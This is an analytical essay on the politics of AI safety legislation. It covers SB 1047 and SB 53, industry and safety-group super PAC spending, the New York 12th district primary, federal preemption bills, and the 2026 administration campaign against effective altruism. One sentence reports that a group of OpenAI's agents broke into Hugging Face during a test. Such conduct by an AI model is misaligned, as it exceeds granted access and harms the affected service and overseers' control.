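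The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, six votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows that seven Democrats voted against it, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley, and two Republicans voted for it. The Senate accepted the amended text 30–9 the next day. One senator had voted against the bill in May, so the increase is a rough measure of what the summer's campaign against it had achieved.

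### Objections to the text

Most opponents argued about what the bill would do. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told KQED that the bill would lead start-ups to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". But the $100 million threshold exempted almost every start-up. Anthropic expected the burden to fall on companies like itself and to be manageable.

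The indirect effect on start-ups was a more serious worry, because many of them build on open models, which anyone can download and alter. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so it does not support Li's claim that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI. But the ban on releasing a dangerous model also covered the risks that altered copies might pose, and a developer cannot stop strangers from removing the safeguards on a model it has published. Meta, which published its strongest models, would have had to show before each large release that it had taken reasonable care against this.

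Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, developed the point in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They feared that the bill would push developers towards closed models and entrench the large AI companies. They also thought it would do little for safety, because someone in another state could publish the same model and Californians could download it. The bill's supporters could answer that nearly all the companies able to train such models would want to do business in California and would have to comply.

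A joint letter from trade associations and policy groups, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Regulating misuse is reasonable for ordinary harms, because a person who commits fraud with an AI model can usually be sued or prosecuted. It works badly for the disasters the bill addressed. A terrorist group that fine-tunes a published model, to use Alexander's example, would ignore a California law on misuse.

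The two sides also disagreed about who should regulate AI. OpenAI wanted the federal government to do it. The California Chamber of Commerce also favored federal regulation in its *Floor Alert* (2024), which told Assembly members that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support the same bill in Congress, and suspected that it would not. Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that members of a Congress gridlocked on AI would obstruct a state that was acting. Lofgren and Eshoo had in effect already answered this objection, saying that they had often defended California's laws against federal override but were making an exception. They considered AI safety an unsolved technical problem, with standards and tests too immature to write into law.

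Calvin answered the complaint about hypothetical risks by saying that many eminent scientists took them seriously, and that people did not need to believe in a robot uprising to support the bill. Four well-known figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called the bill "remarkably light-touch" in an open letter.

Some attacks on the bill were made in bad faith. In 2024, some venture capital firms spread a rumour that it would send start-up founders to jail (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed the claim among the misrepresentations of the bill. The rumour's only basis was a perjury clause that the sponsors had included in February, in the earlier versions of the bill, which punished lying to the state and applied only to developers of enormous models.

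### Objections to the backers

The accusation against the backers concerned Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and a co-founder of Gray Swan, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI models and making them more secure. Gray Swan announced itself on 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for the bill. Pirate Wires pointed out that SB 1047 would make large developers test their models and hire auditors, so Hendrycks might profit from a market that the center had helped to create. It connected this to the center's links to effective altruism and its grants from Open Philanthropy.

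Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would resemble an accounting firm's, checking whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that a developer would still need testing tools to produce something to show the auditor. That is a fair point, but it would apply to any seller of such tools, and only a handful of customers would have been large enough for the bill to cover.

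In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on the bill and said that it would never be a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain an unpaid adviser. Alexander valued the stake at about $20 million. Divesting removed any future gain, but Hendrycks had still held the stake while campaigning. Critics could still mention the episode, as Fortune (2024) did in a profile in November. A funder could have foreseen this, because the head of a group sponsoring a safety bill was starting a safety company in the same months.

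The opponents had financial interests too. Alexander quoted a report that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither her article nor the politicians who cited it had mentioned this. Her interest did her little political damage. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed the bill, he named her first among the experts he would work with on AI. The difference between her treatment and Hendrycks's probably has less to do with the size of their conflicts of interest than with their public standing. Li was famous as a scientist, while many people in Sacramento first heard of Hendrycks because of the bill.

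Some critics also called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. After OpenAI opposed it, Mowshowitz invited these critics to withdraw the claim, and Alexander knew of nobody who did. The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is strong evidence that they had not arranged the bill. It is weaker evidence that the bill would not have given them an advantage over competitors, because a large company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more.

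### What the attacks on the backers changed

In his three-page *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called Wiener's bill "well-intentioned" but objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill took no account of whether a model was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He did not mention the sponsors, their donors or Hendrycks.

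A governor would seldom mention such things, so his silence proves little. His stated reasons are also odd. Nobody in the debate had asked for the bill to cover small models, and its opponents' main fear was that it might. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply, TheZvi countered that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom's message makes more sense as an argument for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models, which many opponents preferred. Other reasons may also have mattered more to him than the ones he gave.

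Alexander's sources believed that rich technology investors had persuaded the governor. They named Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election, as well as Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. They thought these men won because they had spent decades building political influence, while the safety movement had only just begun. The sources were anonymous and had just lost, so they had reason to blame billionaires instead of their own drafting. Even so, they did not mainly blame smears against their donors, which would also have been an easy complaint for the losing side to make.

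Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". He had an interest in saying so, because he wanted changes to the text. But the amendments fit his account, since Wiener made some of the largest concessions in August, after most opponents had taken their positions.

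Lofgren seems to have cared more about the safety movement's scientific reputation than about who paid for it. The best evidence is the letter she and Eshoo wrote a month after the Hendrycks story broke. They did not use the story, although any damaging argument would have helped them at the time. They praised parts of the bill, including the whistleblower protections and new rules on public reporting, but complained that AI safety researchers disagreed about basic definitions. Lofgren had also signed the 2023 letter to NIST that criticised the field's research.

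Polls show no public backlash either. Opponents published one with heavily slanted wording. People on both sides then agreed on neutral wording, and Alexander reports that Californians polled with it favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majorities in both parties. But few voters are likely to have followed the bill closely, and a question about its contents cannot measure what people thought of its donors. Lobbying records are even less useful for this, because California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but not to break down the spending by bill or disclose what their lobbyists argued.

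The evidence suggests that the identity of the bill's backers caused only a small part of the opposition. Companies facing liability, their investors and defenders of open models all had their own reasons to oppose the bill. The attack on Hendrycks led him to give up his stake and gave critics a good story, but no vote or official decision can be traced to it.

### What California passed instead

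Newsom's advisers, led by Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, published their final report in June 2025. They recommended public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and independent assessment of companies' claims. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July he added disclosure rules similar to what the report recommended.

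Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The sponsors still had a link to effective altruism, because the Secure AI Project's co-founder Nick Beckstead had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy.

Industry fought less hard this time. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents that July, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair, asked for amendments. Wiener then made further concessions, including cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and barring cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, according to a later analysis by the committee. Anthropic endorsed the bill outright. The Assembly passed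 it 45–7 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
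| Safety plan | Write it, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Much the same |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the models they control | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
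| Cloud companies | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects a narrower group of employees, without contractors |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Both bills required large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. SB 1047 would also have let the state challenge a plan as inadequate and seek damages if a company had been careless. Under SB 53, a company can adopt a weak plan and still comply fully if it describes the plan honestly. A $1 million penalty is also trivial for a company with revenue of $500 million or more, so the law relies mostly on publicity and on employees willing to speak up.

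In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which lay out a framework for independent auditing of AI systems. SB 1047 had included auditing, but SB 53 had dropped it.

### A costly defeat or a first step

On the pessimistic reading, the sponsors asked for too much and lost the strongest parts of their bill. California still has no duty of care for frontier models, and passing a modest law may have made legislators less willing to pass a demanding one. The sponsors might also have won most of SB 53's provisions in 2024. Lofgren and Eshoo already supported whistleblower protection and public reporting that August, and Amodei wrote that transparency had "very few downsides". After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and California has since legislated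 on all three.

The delay between SB 1047 and SB 53 was shorter than their start dates suggest. Most of SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect. But SB 1047's large civil penalties would have applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onwards, the day SB 53 took effect.

On an optimistic reading, SB 1047 made the later laws possible. Newsom rejected the bill while insisting that California could not wait for a catastrophe, which made it awkward for him to do nothing afterwards. He appointed the advisers because of the veto, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report. The fight also gave companies a harsher bill to compare SB 53 with. A trade association that accepts a disclosure law after defeating a liability law might well have fought the disclosure law if that had come first. New York's governor signed a similar act in December 2025, on condition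 that the legislature bring it closer to California's.

Neither reading can be proved, because AI systems improved a great deal between the two bills and concern about them grew. Expressing support for disclosure in August 2024 also carried little risk, since nobody was then proposing a bill that required only disclosure. Within California, though, the result is hard to call a backlash in the sense used here. The state went from no frontier AI law to one within a year, under the same governor and with two of the same sponsors, and it has since added to that law. If the campaign did lasting damage, it was more likely in national politics, where Andreessen Horowitz went on to finance an AI industry super PAC and Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

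## Election spending and federal preemption after SB 1047

In August 2025, less than a year after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed the bill, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Ron Conway, one of the investors whom SB 1047's supporters blamed for the veto, became a donor. Unlike a lobbying campaign against a single bill, which ends when the bill does, a funded super PAC can threaten legislators anywhere in the country before they have drafted anything.

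### Leading the Future

Two experienced operatives, Republican Zac Moffatt and Democrat Josh Vlasto, run the network. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a main super PAC collects money that Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission spends on Republicans, while a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements and does not have to name its donors.

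The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. The larger figure presumably includes pledges and money raised by the network's other arms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, so these four people could account for nearly all of the committee's total. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also gave. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections and that the Brockmans give in a personal capacity.

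Leading the Future says it wants one federal framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Moffatt told Fox News that the group supports candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework" (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Its opponents say it wants no regulation at all. The group's advertisements don't show which is true, because some barely mention AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of the first, which praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only investing in American technology to beat China.

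The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, where Vlasto had been a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio, who lost. Other politicians could see from this that opposing the industry was risky, even if Fairshake spent nothing against them. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state AI regulation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

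In 2025 OpenAI also used a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The nonprofits included Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53. According to Zeff's article on Silicon Valley and the safety advocates, OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and also asked Encode for communications about SB 53.

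Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had become suspicious when several organisations opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. He wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, so a question about its ties to him was at least relevant, but the connection between the lawsuit and Encode's work on a California bill is less clear.

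Nathan Calvin, who had moved to Encode from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the small watchdog group The Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena. Other nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. These are the recipients' own accounts, but a demand for documents is a heavier burden for an organisation with a handful of staff than for OpenAI.

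### Public First Action and its donors

Late in 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a network that Newsday says was explicitly intended to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group at the centre of the network, sends money to three super PACs: the nonpartisan Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

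Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that the at least $5.5 million Public First Action had passed to its super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, whose names the group keeps private. Six people had also given openly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz).

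The condition on Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is weaker than it looks, because the group also pays for work outside elections, such as educating the public about AI policy. If Anthropic covers those costs, the group can spend more of its other money on candidates.

The later totals are hard to reconcile with the condition. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Other donors had therefore given about $40 million, yet Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. It may have raised more in the last weeks, or counted spending that does not legally qualify as influencing a federal election. Anthropic may also have given its later money without the condition.

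Carson told Newsday that the group was not merely a tool of Anthropic, because nongovernmental organisations had given it $30 million before the company gave anything. If any of those organisations were charitable foundations, their money could not lawfully have gone to campaigning either. The safety movement's election spending seems to come mostly from people who work in or around AI companies rather than from the foundations that pay for its fellowships and think tanks, but few voters or politicians are likely to make that distinction.

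### The race for New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does in California. In 2026 Bores ran for the US House in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would in effect decide the winner.

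Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, before Hochul had signed the act. By the time of the primary, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from Palantir employees and getting help from rival AI groups, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Attacking him over Palantir was an odd choice for a network with Lonsdale among its donors, but probably a better one in a Democratic primary than attacking him for regulating AI companies.

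Bores made AI the centre of his campaign. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and emergency plans that might include a way to shut down AI development. In April he also proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier companies, to compensate people who lost their jobs.

Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, and safety groups spent over $19 million supporting him. More than $13 million of the supporting money came from Jobs and Democracy. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, and $2.5 million came from DREAM NYC, whose backers were AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety. A watchdog group said that DREAM NYC's ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record by AdImpact's count, cited in the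 Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Micah Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had been the favourite from the start. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent on the race. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, so Bores seems to have gained mostly at the expense of the other candidates.

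Neither side got what it had paid for. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" and pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores (Fortune, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the safety groups had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" and said future victories would build on his campaign. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found neither a simple victory for industry money nor a sign that candidates would now avoid AI safety.

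Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, is more pessimistic. In *The Flood*, he argues that concentrated, visible spending invites counterspending, and that an opponent can neutralise it for a fraction of the cost. He also thinks that spending AI money on any race makes that race about AI. By his account, congressional leaders have begun encouraging members to take no position on AI, and some candidates refuse to discuss it. If he is right, the damage extends well beyond one Manhattan seat, though he names no one who has gone silent.

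Bores's work on AI regulation made him a target, so the link between this spending and a particular safety bill is clearer than the link between most of the opposition to SB 1047 and that bill's backers. It is much less certain that the spending caused his defeat, because he lost by four points to a candidate with nearly every local advantage and might well have lost anyway.

### The November 2026 midterms

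Both networks focused on primaries. The Intercept, a news site, analysed election filings and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to HR NEWS. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The fullest account of the results is NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news story.

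| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Some winners | Jared Moskowitz, Ben McAdams | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Valerie Foushee |
| Some losers | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout | Several Republicans |

Leading the Future's success rate is higher mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. It did poorly in competitive races. Its most conspicuous failure was Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of what the network and a closely linked super PAC spent on Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

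Public First's results are not much better evidence of what money can do, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins and most of the known winners it supported were Democrats. Several of the Republicans it supported lost. AI did matter to voters, and two-thirds said in NBC's exit poll that it would do society more harm than good. But much of their anger was about data centres, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks that safety donors worry about. Carson himself explained Graham's defeat by saying that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

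Winning candidates do not always agree with the funders of their advertisements. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his election. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

Leading the Future provoked a backlash of its own. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October, Conway distanced himself from the network and said he would not give again. Leading the Future still intends to spend in the 2028 elections.

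The 2026 results are fairly encouraging for state legislators considering sponsoring an AI bill. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is going to Congress, as is Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, whose frontier AI bill failed in February, won a primary against a sitting state senator by more than two to one and will take the seat. Of these sponsors, only Bores lost, though he was the only one Leading the Future had singled out for attack.

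### Attempts to override state AI laws

A federal law could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so preemption is a greater danger to safety donors than any lost election. Republicans made the first serious attempt in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

The moratorium was a response to state AI laws in general. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a technology trade group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few of these can have concerned frontier models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 by then, and SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing. The coalition against the moratorium was just as broad and, according to Leicht, included child-safety groups, labour unions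 and right-wing populists, most of whom care little about catastrophic risk.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Republicans and their allies were trying again that November, circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Congress passed no such measure, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money from a federal broadband programme.

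An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can put pressure on a state to change one. Colorado is the best example. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would partly override a law like Colorado's. The administration thus put its heaviest pressure on a civil rights law, the kind of law that critics had accused the AI safety movement of neglecting.

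The White House did oppose a frontier safety bill in Utah, Fiefia's HB 286. The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, and it likewise required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

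In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more detailed plan in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have enacted a federal version of the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

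Several prominent safety groups rejected that trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks such treatment teaches politicians that the safety movement will attack them for proposing a compromise on AI safety. He concedes that the groups had a reason to refuse, since they expected better terms if they waited. They had also promised to oppose preemption alongside allies who would never accept it in return for rules on frontier models. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, also signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

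On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists preventing a "patchwork of state regulations" as one of the bill's purposes. Of all the federal preemption proposals, the FRONTIER Act responds most directly to the safety movement's state laws. It would also give the movement the most, since it would put similar duties into federal law, along with independent audits.

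So far, the broadest attacks on state AI laws have had the least to do with safety donors. The moratorium and the executive order would probably have come even if nobody had funded SB 1047, because states were also regulating deepfakes, discrimination and chatbots. The proposal most directly aimed at safety-backed laws copies much of their content, so it is hard to call it a backlash unless it turns out weaker than the state laws it would replace.

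Trahan has since moved towards the states, publishing an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. This may vindicate the groups that held out for better terms, but Democrats had also just won the House, so she no longer needed Republican votes there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The original bill has been in committee since July and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, unless it passes first. A new version would still need 60 votes in a Senate with 56 Democrats, and then Trump's signature.

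## The Trump administration's 2026 campaign against effective altruism

The opponents of SB 1047 and the funders of Leading the Future were mostly companies and investors. In September 2026, federal officials joined the attack and targeted effective altruism by name. Their complaint grew out of one David Sacks made a year earlier about a single company.

### From one company to a movement

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s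 AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Sacks had one good example in SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. But very few of that year's state AI bills concerned frontier models, so Anthropic can hardly have been behind most of the bills.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted it too and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman was also defending the company. SB 1047's supporters had blamed him and other investors for the bill's veto.

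Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract and be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using its technology. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, which took the administration's side, was already presenting the dispute as a fight with effective altruists. Futrelle (2026) noted in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that Hegseth himself mocked the company's "defective altruism".

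### The summer of 2026

Several events then brought AI risk to national attention. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Two AI safety researchers at Google DeepMind soon announced that they had left too.

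On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the government and rival companies to coordinate on slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours. When markets opened on Monday, chip stocks fell. Futrelle thinks the fall provoked Trump, and the timing fits, though the administration had opposed AI regulation long before then.

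### Posts, memes and a memo

That Monday Trump called fears of AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he claimed that the people warning about AI were the same people who opposed data centres and had once warned about climate change. He added that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have the country's interests in mind.

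The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026) reported both attacks in the Axios article *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, along with Sacks's argument that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" could handicap the United States against other countries.

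The previous October, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using regulation to hurt its competitors. According to Futrelle, he now also thinks the ultimate aim is "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions. The two accusations fit together badly, because a company that wants an advantage over its rivals has little reason to want a world authority over itself.

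Friendly media and executives joined the campaign. On 15 September Fox News published Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, which named Coefficient Giving and its spending plans for AI. Two days later Semafor published Gold (2026), *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, which described how the administration used memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, accused the movement of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

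The fullest statement of the case was a memo that began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, although AFP later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranked "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them to Amodei, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who had been the movement's best-known donor.

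The memo named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also named his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, and called these ties "the Anthropic knot". The family ties are real and public, but Amodei's role in building the movement is more doubtful. The usual account credits the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill with founding it, and Amodei says he doesn't belong to it. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety.

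### Critics on the left

The movement could not count on Trump's opponents to defend it. Futrelle ridiculed the administration's conspiracy theory but argued that effective altruism had far worse faults than worrying about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit", though the donor had invested in an AI company.

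The critics in the two magazines objected more to the power of rich donors than to AI regulation. A Democrat who agrees with them could still vote for a safety bill, but might not want to be seen taking advice from a group that Moskovitz funds.

### The Stanford Review's claim of a plan

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further than most critics and claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It treated the response to the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as parts of one operation. Its evidence was mostly connections between the people involved, including past jobs, political donations, accounts on an effective altruism forum, marriages and former relationships.

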